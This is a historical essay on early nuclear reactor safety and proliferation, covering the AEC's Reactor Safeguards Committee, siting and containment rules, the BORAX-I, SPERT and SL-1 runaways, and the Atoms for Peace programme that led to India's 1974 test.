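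The other approach is to calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent shutdown devices each fail once in a thousand attempts, they will fail together once in a million. This requires failure data for each device, which nobody had collected in 1950, and confidence that no single fault can disable both.

The request also exposed a gap in the committee's own method. Someone can always imagine a worse accident, so an assessment has to exclude some possibilities, such as a meteorite strike. Teller's committee considered only "plausible" accidents, and the AEC later used the term "maximum credible accident". Both terms imply a judgement about probability without specifying a probability. The committee had asked General Electric for a number that would have made the judgement explicit, but received none, and the AEC continued to rely on such terms.

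The committee continued to make recommendations on Hanford's production reactors while they operated. *Recommendations by Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1955), a letter to the AEC's Hanford office, responds to a further set.

### From distance to containment

If nobody can say how likely a reactor accident is, one solution is an exclusion distance, a radius around the reactor within which nobody may live. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on knowing how the accident will happen, because the radioactive cloud generally becomes thinner as it travels, whatever breaks.

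The disadvantage is that larger reactors need more land. The quantity of fission products is roughly proportional to a reactor's power. On the crude assumption that the concentration in the cloud falls with the square of the distance, the safe distance grows with the square root of the power. A plant that produces 3,000,000 kilowatts of heat has twelve times the power of the 250,000-kilowatt reactor discussed at Geneva in 1955, so it would need a radius about 3.5 times as large and twelve times as much empty land.

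Electricity companies wanted reactors closer to cities and industry because, as McCullough and colleagues pointed out, a power station usually has to be fairly close to its customers. The General Electric Review (1955) announced the Dresden plant, which Commonwealth Edison planned to build 47 miles from Chicago. It would produce 180,000 kilowatts of electricity and be the largest plant of its type so far.

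One solution was to enclose the reactor in a containment structure. General Electric put a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, inside a huge steel sphere, and the Shippingport power station near Pittsburgh also had containment when it started up in 1957. Steel spheres about an inch thick were common in this period, according to *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer's proposal to change the limits that the AEC chose.

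The AEC set those limits in its siting rule of 1962. DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, explain how to apply it to a water-cooled reactor:

1. Assume the maximum credible accident, in which a large pipe breaks, the cooling water flashes into steam and the fuel melts.
2. Assume that the core releases into the building all of its noble gases (such as krypton and xenon), half of its iodine and similar elements, and 1 percent of its solid fission products.
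3. Assume that half of the released iodine sticks to surfaces and the rest stays in the air.
4. Let the building leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day.
5. Find the distance at which a person outdoors for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid gland, which collects iodine.

The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm. By the Geneva paper's figures, a rapid whole-body dose of 400 rem would kill about half of the people who received it. The distance in the last step marks the edge of the exclusion area. A zone with few residents surrounds this area, and the same limits apply at the zone's outer edge for the whole time that the cloud takes to pass. The nearest large town must be at least a third farther away than that edge.

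In this calculation, the containment building leaks about one part in 12,000 of its air in two hours. Only a quarter of the core's iodine is in that air, so about one part in 48,000 of the iodine gets out. If the building were wide open, people outside could receive up to 12,000 times as much. On the same crude assumption about distance, containment can therefore reduce exposure by as much as moving the reactor about 110 times farther away.

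The rule was less scientific than it looked. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that their method produced distances generally consistent with the sites the AEC was already approving. They also warned that 25 and 300 rem were reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable doses for the public. Parillo calls the 300 rem thyroid limit somewhat arbitrary, because the radiation standards of the time would have implied 150 rem.

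The AEC still relied partly on distance. A 1961 draft of the rule said that even an accident too severe to count as credible should not cause a catastrophic number of deaths. Several commenters objected to this wording, and the AEC left it out of the final rule. But it kept the extra distance from large towns, partly because accidents worse than the credible ones were conceivable.

That was sensible, because the rest of the calculation assumed that the building would stay intact. Distance gives some protection even if the analysis of the accident is wrong, while containment protects people only if the accident is no more violent than the designers expected. In 1966, reviewers began to doubt that containment would survive a meltdown in the largest new plants. By the late 1970s, some people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that designers could make almost any site look acceptable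 on paper by adding enough safety equipment. A task force recommended fixed minimum distances instead, but after many objections the commission kept the dose calculations.

### Good criteria or good luck?

In 1955 the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, told a congressional committee that the agency's "extraordinary reactor safety record" owed much to the strict criteria of the Safeguards Committee. That August, however, the committee's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, and two of its members, Mark Mills and Edward Teller, said in Geneva that everyone had been "exceedingly lucky" that no runaway reactor had yet killed anybody, and that such luck would not last indefinitely.

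A clean record that short could not show which explanation was right, and it was clean only for reactors. *Criticality Accidents*, a later review of accidental chain reactions, records two laboratory deaths, which followed accidents at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. Both men were working by hand with plutonium bomb cores. People who understood the physics very well had already made fatal mistakes.

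The Geneva paper appears in the United Nations' *Proceedings of the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956). It contains the committee's views on safety policy as well as calculations of runaways and decay heat. McCullough and his two colleagues began by saying that absolute safety is impossible and that the aim is an acceptable, calculated risk. They then distinguished reactor workers, who accept the danger in return for pay or because the work interests them, from people off the site, who have made no such choice. They considered it a mandatory moral obligation to protect these neighbours.

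They called reactors "deceptively safe". A reactor runs away only after several serious mistakes, so it can operate for years without an accident. But over a long enough period people will make those mistakes, and they tend to relax when nothing goes wrong. The three men wanted operators to be as careful after ten safe years as on the first day. Their prediction was about people rather than physics, which helps to explain why the good record did not reassure them.

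They trusted intrinsic stability most. In some reactors, reactivity falls so quickly as the temperature rises that the reactor can hardly overheat. They joked that only a Maxwell demon could make such a reactor misbehave, whereas a mere gremlin could upset an ordinary reactor, which depends on its control system. (Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that defeats the laws of heat by sorting molecules one by one.)

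The alternative, which they called administrative control, was to load fuel carefully, start up slowly, test all the equipment before it became radioactive, and supervise closely afterwards. They thought this less reliable, because a foolish enough person can defeat any system, but they conceded that nearly all reactors would need some of it. To reduce the dependence on operators, the committee was urging engineers to develop an automatic "fuse", a sealed device that nobody could adjust or tamper with and that would shut down a runaway reactor within about a second.

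### Checking the inventory

The paper's figure of 300 million curies one day after shutdown is easy to check from the core's decay heat at that time, 1,700 kilowatts. McCullough and colleagues assumed that an average radioactive decay releases one million electronvolts, so this heat requires about 10¹⁹ decays per second. A curie is 37 billion decays per second, so the total is just under 300 million curies.

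The paper gives the permitted limit in air as 10⁻⁷ milligrams of fission products per cubic *centimetre*, but this should be per cubic metre, because the paper's estimate of how much air a reactor could contaminate works only with that unit. The paper's workplace limit for chlorine is 2.9 milligrams per cubic metre, so weight for weight the fission products were about 30 million times as dangerous to breathe. Industry handles chlorine in much larger quantities, but not nearly large enough to offset that difference. McCullough and colleagues concluded that radioactive poisons were essentially a new kind of problem.

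### Which of the accidents happened?

McCullough and colleagues divided the accidents that could release fission products into runaways, meltdowns caused by decay heat, and chemical reactions. All three later occurred, but this is weak evidence of foresight, because almost any serious reactor accident involves too much power, too little cooling or something burning. The detailed predictions are a better test.

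They were most accurate about chemical reactions. They had described a fire in an air-cooled graphite reactor, and two years later one happened at Windscale in England. They had also warned about hot uranium reacting with water. At Fukushima in 2011, a similar reaction between steam and hot metal, mainly the zirconium that encased the fuel, produced the hydrogen that blew up the reactor buildings.

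The meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a failure in the pumping system, one of the causes they had listed. The containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material, as they had hoped. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the power supplies. Workers pumped in water from fire engines, a remedy much like one the Geneva paper had suggested, but too late to prevent three meltdowns.

The predictions about runaways were mixed. In 1961 a runaway at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, killed the three men on the site but nobody outside it, which fits the paper's view that a runaway by itself threatens mainly the people nearby. McCullough and colleagues had also singled out as especially dangerous any reactor whose reactivity rises as it heats up. The Chernobyl reactor, which ran away in 1986, had a related flaw, since its reactivity rose when its cooling water boiled.

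However, the paper also stated that in large reactors with slow neutrons "nothing like an explosion really occurs", and that in most cases the building would need to be gas-tight but not explosion-proof. Chernobyl was a large reactor with slow neutrons, and explosions destroyed its building. The paper did not rule out explosions altogether, since it allowed for a violent chemical reaction after a runaway. But its general reassurance was wrong about the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, and a designer who followed it would have built a containment that was too weak.

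They were more accurate about the consequences for the public. They had warned that people might have to evacuate a large city, abandon a major watershed and stay away from the site for years. Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people, the day after the Chernobyl explosion. At Fukushima, where nobody died of acute radiation sickness, more than 100,000 people left their homes.

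## Reactors destroyed on purpose and by accident: BORAX-I, SPERT and SL-1

The Reactor Safeguards Committee assessed possible accidents on paper. Some questions were too hard to answer that way, so in the 1950s engineers in the Idaho desert began deliberately making reactors run away, and eventually blowing them up.

The most important unknown was whether boiling water would stop a runaway in a water-cooled reactor before the fuel melted. In such a reactor, the water is usually also the moderator. If the power runs away, the fuel heats up and boils the water next to it. The steam pushes water out of the core, so fewer neutrons slow down and the reactivity falls.

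A simple calculation suggested that it would. In the small test reactor that settled the matter, boiling enough water to fill the whole core with steam would take less than 0.09 megajoules, a trivial amount. But J. R. Dietrich, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, found this figure almost useless. He explained in *Experimental Determinations of the Self-Regulation and Safety of Operating Water-Moderated Reactors*, presented to the 1955 Geneva conference, that the fuel has to get hot before it can boil anything, and heating it to the boiling point took about 4 megajoules. The steam then has to build up enough pressure to throw the water out, and some of it condenses in the cooler water nearby. Even after two hundred experiments, nobody had a complete theory of the process. Computers could not make up for the lack of one. The NRC's historian describes a 1959 program for a different kind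 of accident that modelled a single fuel rod and took minutes to produce one data point.

### Two hundred runaways and an explosion

Samuel Untermyer, an engineer at Argonne, thought that boiling would protect a reactor and proposed building one to test the idea. He and Walter Zinn, the laboratory's director, got the AEC's support for BORAX-I, which started up in 1953.

The reactor was a tank of water four feet wide and thirteen feet high, standing in a larger tank half buried in the ground. It held up to thirty fuel elements made of thin plates of uranium and aluminium. Four control rods worked in the usual way, but springs could eject the fifth, in the centre, downward out of the core in about a fifth of a second. In a typical test, operators in a trailer half a mile away brought the reactor to criticality at about one watt and ejected the central rod. The power rose exponentially until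 steam stopped it, and a timer then dropped the other four rods to end the test.

The experimenters gradually made the runaways more severe. In the most violent test of 1953, an excess reactivity of about 2.1 percent made the power rise with an e-folding time of five milliseconds. The reactor threw water thirty feet into the air and bent its fuel plates, but the plates came nowhere near melting, which confirmed Untermyer's prediction.

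By 1954 Argonne wanted to replace BORAX-I with a larger reactor, and Untermyer and Zinn proposed destroying the old one. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, Zinn told the AEC that in the worst situation imaginable, the site would be out of use for some weeks while it was decontaminated. The AEC agreed to the plan after discussing it with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

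The team fitted a stronger central rod, worth about 4 percent in reactivity, and filled the tank with cold water to make the runaway worse. They wanted the fuel to just begin to melt. Wind delayed the test by a day, and they ejected the rod on the morning of 22 July 1954. A dark column shot up about 80 feet. INL recounts that Zinn told the man at the controls to put the rods back in, and the man replied that one of them was flying through the air.

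The predictions and results appear in Dietrich (1955), in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| e-folding time | 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Energy released | 80 megajoules | 135 megajoules |
| Fuel plates melted | about 4 percent | most of them |
| Radiation dose at the control trailer | unimportant | less than 10 milliroentgens |

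The pressure in BORAX-I's tank, which was designed for about 8.5 atmospheres, reached at least 400 and probably more than 680. The explosion tore the tank apart and threw the one-ton control rod mechanism thirty feet into the air.

A later list of accidental chain reactions, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, includes the test and gives the cause as "Estimate of expected excursion too low". INL's history adds that the crew, afraid that the rod would stick in front of their visitors, ejected it with as much force as they could. The extra force can't explain the error, because the runaway was slightly slower than planned and still released 70 percent more energy.

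Dietrich blamed the extrapolation, since the estimate relied on a handful of much milder cold-water tests from 1953. When he plotted the energies of all the cold-water runaways on logarithmic scales, the final test lay roughly on the same straight line as the others. The fit offers limited reassurance, because he drew the line after the explosion and had to subtract 4 megajoules from every test to get it, an amount he called somewhat arbitrary.

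The energy estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.7, which is respectable for a first attempt, but this moderate error in energy meant a huge error in damage. Steam forms at the surface of a fuel plate, and in the slower runaways the centre was only a few percent hotter than the surface. In the final test, the temperature rise at the centre was more than twice that at the surface, so the metal inside could melt before the surface had boiled enough water to stop the reaction. Most of the core then melted while in contact with cold water. Nobody had tested this on a large scale before.

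Even after the explosion, it was unclear whether steam alone had caused it or whether aluminium had also reacted chemically with the water and added energy. Dietrich found nothing that ruled out steam alone, but he could not rule out the chemical reaction either, because a small fraction of the aluminium would have been enough.

The team predicted the danger to people much more accurately than the explosion. They expected no important radiation exposure at the trailer, and there was none. Nearly all of the fuel landed within 350 feet. The wind reversed about two hours later and carried some radioactivity back over the testing station, but it was too dilute to be dangerous. These predictions relied only on an upper limit on the radioactive material in the core and plenty of empty land, so the mistake about the explosion did not make them wrong.

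### SPERT and the missing warning

The AEC started a longer programme in Idaho in 1955, the Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests, or SPERT. The researchers varied the temperature, pressure and flow of the water, and tried several kinds of fuel. They also wanted to know whether the jump from harmless geyser to explosion would give any warning, so in 1962 they took a core of aluminium plates to destruction in steps. The results are in Nyer, Bright and McWhorter, in *Reactor excursion behavior*:

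| Energy released | Share of the core melted | Peak pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 megajoules | less than 1 percent | half an atmosphere |
| 19 megajoules | about 3 percent | half an atmosphere |
| 31 megajoules | about 35 percent | roughly 270 atmospheres |

Anyone who had seen only the first two rows would have expected a pressure of perhaps one atmosphere in the third test. The pressure pulse came after the reactor's natural protection had stopped the chain reaction. The core exploded, probably because molten metal suddenly turned the surrounding water to steam. Chemical analysis indicated that a reaction between aluminium and water released about 3.5 megajoules, which partly answered the question BORAX-I had left open.

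Power stations mostly use rods of uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly, so steam forms too slowly to stop a fast runaway. The main protection is instead that uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. In two severe SPERT tests on oxide fuel, calculations based on this effect matched the measured power until two fuel rods burst. The bursts did not break any other rods, and the hot powder that escaped boiled some water and helped to shut the reactor down.

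Some thresholds can be predicted. A small reactor designed for use in space had fuel that would give off hydrogen at a known temperature, and when engineers destroyed it in another test, the results agreed well with their analysis. Time's *Nuclear Energy Destruction on Jackass Flats* reports that a rocket reactor called Kiwi also blew up almost exactly as Los Alamos had calculated. The space reactor's designers knew beforehand what would break and at what temperature, whereas engineers working with aluminium plates in water had to find out by experiment.

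### Two accidents already on record

By the end of 1955, two accidents had shown that a reactor's response to heat depends on its design. In December 1952, operators at Chalk River in Canada lost control of NRX, a large research reactor that used heavy water to slow its neutrons and ordinary water to cool its fuel. Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so when the coolant boiled away, the reactivity rose, the opposite of what happened in BORAX-I. Several shut-off rods had also failed to drop into the core. The operators stopped the reaction by draining the heavy water, but part of the core had melted.

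In November 1955, Argonne staff melted nearly half the core of EBR-I, a small fast reactor near the BORAX site. They had deliberately stopped the coolant flow while investigating why the reactor's power was unstable. When the power began to climb, an operator misunderstood an order and inserted the slow-moving control rods instead of the fast ones. The instability came from thin fuel rods that bent inwards as they heated up, which increased the reactivity. Argonne later built a core that held the fuel rods more rigidly, and it was stable.

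Nobody died in either accident. In both, the reactor heated up in a way its designers had not fully understood, and the rods did not do what the operators expected.

### SL-1

At Geneva, Dietrich concluded from the tests that engineers could design water-cooled reactors to be safe against "any reactivity accident which can occur in practice". McCullough and his colleagues warned at the same conference that reactor operators' luck would run out. A little over five years later, an accident at a small boiling-water reactor in Idaho killed three men.

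SL-1 was a prototype army reactor for supplying heat and electricity to remote bases. Its design drew on BORAX-I, and it too had aluminium fuel plates. On the evening of 3 January 1961, after a shutdown of almost two weeks, a crew of three was reconnecting the control rods to their drives. This meant lifting the central rod about four inches by hand, but someone lifted it much further. General Electric's engineers found the rod jammed 20 inches out when they took the wreck apart, according to the company's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962*.

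SL-1's power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's normal level, in a pulse of about four milliseconds, according to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*. Steam and the breakup of the fuel ended the chain reaction, as in BORAX-I, but too late to save the crew. Nyer and colleagues report that BORAX-I released 135 megajoules and SL-1 released 133, with about the same peak power. The SL-1 accident was very nearly the same as the destruction of BORAX-I, which Argonne had filmed six years earlier.

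Physicists had already demonstrated the danger of a single powerful rod with BORAX-I, which exploded because one rod left the core. The same list of accidents that includes BORAX-I has an even closer precedent from Argonne in June 1952, when someone pulled the central safety rod out of an experimental assembly by hand and set off an accidental chain reaction. Yet SL-1, which was designed for soldiers to operate, could still go critical through the movement of one rod. INL reports that an AEC commissioner announced only after the deaths at SL-1 that future designs would not allow this.

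The earlier analyses largely missed how the reactor would age and how people would look after it. Strips containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, were supposed to hold down the reactivity of the fresh fuel, but they had been crumbling, which left the core more reactive than planned. The control rods were also sticking more and more often. The AEC's investigators described both problems in *Report on the SL-1 Incident* (Nelson, 1961) but cautioned that neither had necessarily caused the explosion. *AEC's Pittman Reports on the SL-1 Accident* mentions the loss of boron as a possible cause by itself, though the position of the central rod was later strong evidence against this.

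Nobody knows why the man lifted the rod so far. General Electric's engineers built a mock-up and asked men of different strengths to lift a rod of the same weight. They concluded that only withdrawal by hand fitted the evidence, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* suggests that the crew were moving the rod up and down to stop it sticking. This is a plausible guess, because three of the five rods had stuck at the shutdown on 23 December.

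No supervisor was there to ask. According to the investigators' report, quoted in *SL 1*, AEC and army officials had thought that night supervisors for routine work would partly defeat the purpose of the project, which was to learn how the plant ran with only military staff. The investigators also found that the AEC had not clearly decided who was responsible for continuing safety inspections, and thought a clearer arrangement might have prevented the accident.

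An inspector could have found the danger without a new experiment by asking how the crew reassembled the reactor and what would happen if a rod stuck and then came loose. The Safeguards Committee's method of imagining the worst could also have caught it, but only if somebody had applied it to maintenance as well as to the physics.

The remote site limited the harm from the radioactivity that escaped. About 80 curies of radioactive iodine got out, which the US Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* treats as insignificant because the reactor stood in an empty desert. In the late 1940s the Safeguards Committee had advised the AEC to put experimental reactors in such a place. Idaho National Laboratory records that Zinn agreed, and said that for a country with so much land, a very conservative attitude to safety was "not an unnecessary luxury".

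### When testing to destruction works

Destroying a small reactor on purpose is a middle course between reasoning about accidents and waiting for them to happen. BORAX-I shows why the final, destructive test is worth doing. Two hundred runaways without a disaster made water-cooled reactors look inherently safe. One more destroyed the reactor and showed the limit of that safety. Without that test, engineers might have discovered the limit through an accident at a power station.

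The method works only if the experimenters can contain the failure even when their prediction is wrong. At BORAX-I they were badly wrong about the damage, but they were half a mile away in the desert, they had a weather forecast, and the core held few fission products because it had run only in short bursts or at low power.

A small test reactor must also resemble the large reactor in the relevant ways. BORAX-I was an excellent model of SL-1 but a poor model of a power station that supplies a city. A large core contains enough fuel for several critical reactors, and distant parts of it influence each other only weakly. In an experiment at the Dresden power station, the neutron populations in two regions of the core took several minutes to settle to the same rate of growth. One part of such a core might run away on its own, which can't happen in a core the size of a barrel.

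The SPERT team could burst oxide fuel safely because they used fresh fuel at low power, but for the same reason they learned little about fuel that had spent years in a reactor at full power and was full of radioactive gas. Nyer and colleagues reported that nobody had tested runaways that began at high power, or reactors in which heating raises the reactivity in part of the core. They also had no data on whether large oxide cores have an explosive threshold. Even so, they judged that good design could make runaways a secondary concern in many power reactors. The tests were on self-limiting reactors, however, so they gave no grounds for confidence in a design like Chernobyl's.

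## Atoms for Peace: a weapons risk foreseen and accepted

Civilian nuclear power could lead to catastrophe through weapons as well as accidents. Reactors make plutonium, as the army's had at Hanford, so spreading them around the world would also spread the means to make bombs. Advisers to the American government worked this out in 1946, before anyone had built a civilian reactor. Within ten years the government was helping other countries build reactors anyway.

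### Safe and dangerous activities

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the question to five consultants, who worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, later the first head of the AEC, and they included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

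In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) considered but rejected the most popular idea of the time, outlawing atomic bombs and sending inspectors to check, because peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Both need uranium, and both need plants to enrich it or reactors to turn it into plutonium. A country could therefore do most of the work for a bomb legally, and only its own promise would stop it from finishing.

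The consultants also doubted that inspection would work in practice. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments and accounts. Able people would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Any country that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

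They proposed an international agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving the safe activities to individual countries:

| Safe enough for individual countries | Dangerous |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Small research reactors that make very little plutonium | Enriching uranium |
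| Power reactors that use "denatured" fuel, with some supervision | Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it |
| | Research on atomic explosives |

This would make inspection much easier. Under an ordinary treaty, an inspector who finds a uranium mine has to establish what the owner will do with the ore. Under the consultants' plan, any mine that the agency did not run would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

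The safe and dangerous categories in the table were not fully separate, because the safe power reactors could get their fuel only from dangerous plants. The consultants reckoned that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. They also expected the boundary between the categories to move as the technology changed, and thought that no agency deserved confidence unless it could keep re-examining that boundary.

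### Could fuel be spoiled for bombs?

Denaturing fuel means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, which makes the fuel much less suitable for a bomb but still usable in a reactor. Isotopes of an element have the same chemical properties, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The consultants thought this would work for both uranium-235 and plutonium, but they acknowledged that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, or might one day find a way to use the mixture in a bomb as it was. They expected that a government that seized the fuel of one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

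Many readers evidently found denaturing more reassuring than the consultants had intended. Twelve days after the report came out, the State Department (1946) published a correction by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that controls based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but if it already had a plant, it might need only months. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but not impossible.

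Plutonium-240, an isotope that makes plutonium less suitable for bombs, builds up the longer fuel stays in the reactor. Operators who remove the fuel early therefore get plutonium with little of that isotope. Whether a reactor makes good bomb material depends partly on how its owner chooses to run it.

The United States put a version of the consultants' plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union blocked it. For the next eight years the main American safeguard was secrecy. The 1946 law that created the AEC severely restricted nuclear cooperation with other countries, as Mazuzan and Walker explain.

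### Why the United States went ahead

By December 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs. On 8 December President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the knowledge of how to build them would eventually reach other nations, "possibly all others" (speech text published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA). He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their material to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The speech and the programme that followed became known as Atoms for Peace.

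If the knowledge was going to spread anyway, secrecy could only delay it. By sharing reactors, the United States might at least get promises and inspections in return. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on how long the delay would be and how good the inspections would be.

Officials understood the danger. Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, the State Department's director of policy planning, warned in *Atomic Control Plan* (1953) that if power reactors became common, many parts of the world would have substantial amounts of fissionable material. He hoped the cost of reactors, the difficulty of converting their material for weapons, and countries' reluctance to lose the electricity would limit the risk. He thought research posed only a minor risk because it would probably involve small quantities of material.

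The Soviet government made the same point more bluntly when it rejected the plan in April 1954. In a note reproduced in the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954), it argued that a power reactor can make more bomb material than it consumes, so the peaceful use of atomic energy could increase the stock of weapons. Moscow had its own reasons for objecting, since it wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, but the technical point was correct. The Soviet Union still started a sharing programme of its own, which *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Jonas, 1958) traces back to 1954.

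The United States had strong political reasons to promote the peaceful atom. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes it as a way to win "hearts and minds" in the Cold War. A January 1955 draft plan for government publicity, *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects*, also proposed announcing peaceful applications before and after news about weapons, so that the weapons would attract less attention. According to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, several leading figures of the period thought they could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons anyway.

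American planners also worried about a much larger diversion than the one that eventually happened. According to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), they assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only when it could destroy 100 American cities. They expected only half of the bombs to reach their targets, so the dangerous number was 200. In later teaching material, NuclearPolicy101 (2025) argues that this reasoning led them to guard against diversions of enough material for hundreds of bombs and to neglect diversions of enough for only a few.

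### Promoters who were also regulators

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the policy a legal basis. It allowed private companies to own reactors and the government to sign agreements to supply other countries. The AEC had to both encourage and regulate the new industry while it continued to make nuclear weapons. The same officials would be judged by how many reactors they got built and how firmly they rejected bad ones. In 1957, Congress helped the industry further by limiting companies' liability for an accident.

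McCullough, Mills and Teller presented their safety paper at the Geneva conference of August 1955. According to the IAEA, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers to the conference. Much of what these papers described had been secret until shortly before.

That October, Harold Knapp, an analyst at the AEC, assessed how the programme would affect the spread of weapons. A State Department official summarised his draft in a memorandum, *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). Knapp thought the main threat came from the growing number of reactors and plutonium separation plants, more than from the material the United States might give away. Any fairly industrialised country could now learn from published sources how to build a separation plant. One that handled around 20 kilograms of plutonium a year would cost about half a million dollars, and a reactor that made 20 to 25 kilograms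 a year would cost 10 to 15 million. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so this was enough for three or four bombs a year. Knapp did not consider the threat remote, and gave the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina as examples.

According to the same memorandum, Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American control plan to the United Nations in 1946, complained to the Secretary of State that the problem no longer seemed to be under active consideration. The official replied that he and his colleagues had it very much in mind as they drafted the statute of the new international agency.

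That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. Like the AEC, it had to both promote nuclear energy and guard against its misuse. It relied largely on inspection, which the consultants of 1946 had thought inadequate by itself. They had wanted an international agency to own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, but the IAEA did neither.

Exports grew quickly. The United States eventually sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries, and the Soviet Union exported over 11 tons, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Unlike denatured fuel, highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

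### From a gift to a test

India is the clearest example of the accepted risk. According to the Nuclear Museum, Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a reactor modelled on NRX, which had partly melted at Chalk River three years earlier. The United States supplied the heavy water to slow the reactor's neutrons. The reactor, which became known as CIRUS, first went critical in July 1960.

In an agreement quoted by Abraham and Ramana, India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products for "peaceful purposes only". It gave the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. But according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, the Canadian agreement contained only minimal safeguards and left India wide scope to use the plutonium for explosives.

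CIRUS, though called a research reactor, was much larger than the research reactors that the consultants of 1946 had considered safe. It produced 40 megawatts of heat. Splitting one gram of uranium releases about one megawatt-day of energy, so a year at full power would use up about 14.6 kilograms. Such a reactor makes somewhat less than a gram of plutonium for each gram it splits, or perhaps 12 kilograms a year, enough for two bombs. Canadian experts gave American diplomats the same figure as an upper limit in the 1960s, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, and said that the fuel had been irradiated lightly enough to give weapons-grade plutonium. India had its own plant next door to extract it, as CNDP (2022), an Indian disarmament coalition, describes. The consultants would have classed both the reactor and the plant as dangerous.

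The warnings became more specific. In 1968 Canadian officials were unsettled to discover that India might be developing a nuclear device. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept a nuclear explosion, even one for civil engineering, as a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. India disagreed, according to the diplomatic cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974). The cable also cites a 1972 opinion of Canada's nuclear regulator that enough material for a first device could easily be diverted and passed off as scrap or processing losses. That year, American analysts predicted that India would probably call an explosive "peaceful" and claim that it had kept its promises, according to *Nixon Era and India Nuclear Program 1972-74*, an online copy of a briefing on the declassified papers.

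Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised work on a device in September 1972, according to *The Peaceful Explosion*. India built it with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, exploded it under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

India's test still surprised Washington, although officials had known for years how India could make a bomb. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* shows that policymakers had given India a low priority and that intelligence agencies had felt "no sense of urgency" about finding out whether a test was coming.

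The dispute over the word "peaceful" was the problem the consultants had described in 1946. India's CIRUS reactor was legal and well known, so compliance depended on what India intended to do with the plutonium, and the two sides disagreed about which intentions were forbidden.

### Was it a bad bargain?

Critics say Atoms for Peace spread the ability to make nuclear bombs. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* quotes Leonard Weiss, who thinks it fair to ask whether the programme sped up proliferation by helping some countries develop more advanced arsenals.

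Defenders of Atoms for Peace see it as a trade in which countries accepted oversight and limits on weapons in return for peaceful technology. Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, calls it a "grand bargain", though she agrees that it accelerated proliferation in some cases. A contributor to the IAEA's bulletin went further and called the agency's safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 the only instruments available to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The IAEA is not a neutral judge of its own value, but it is hard to see how inspectors would have got into so many countries' reactors if those countries had received nothing in exchange.

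India is a poor example of this trade, because it agreed to its reactor's terms before the IAEA existed and gave little more than a promise. CIRUS is therefore strong evidence against the early export terms but weaker evidence against exporting reactors under inspection. The United States tightened its terms after the test. According to *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, Congress passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978 because it was angry to learn of the American role in CIRUS.

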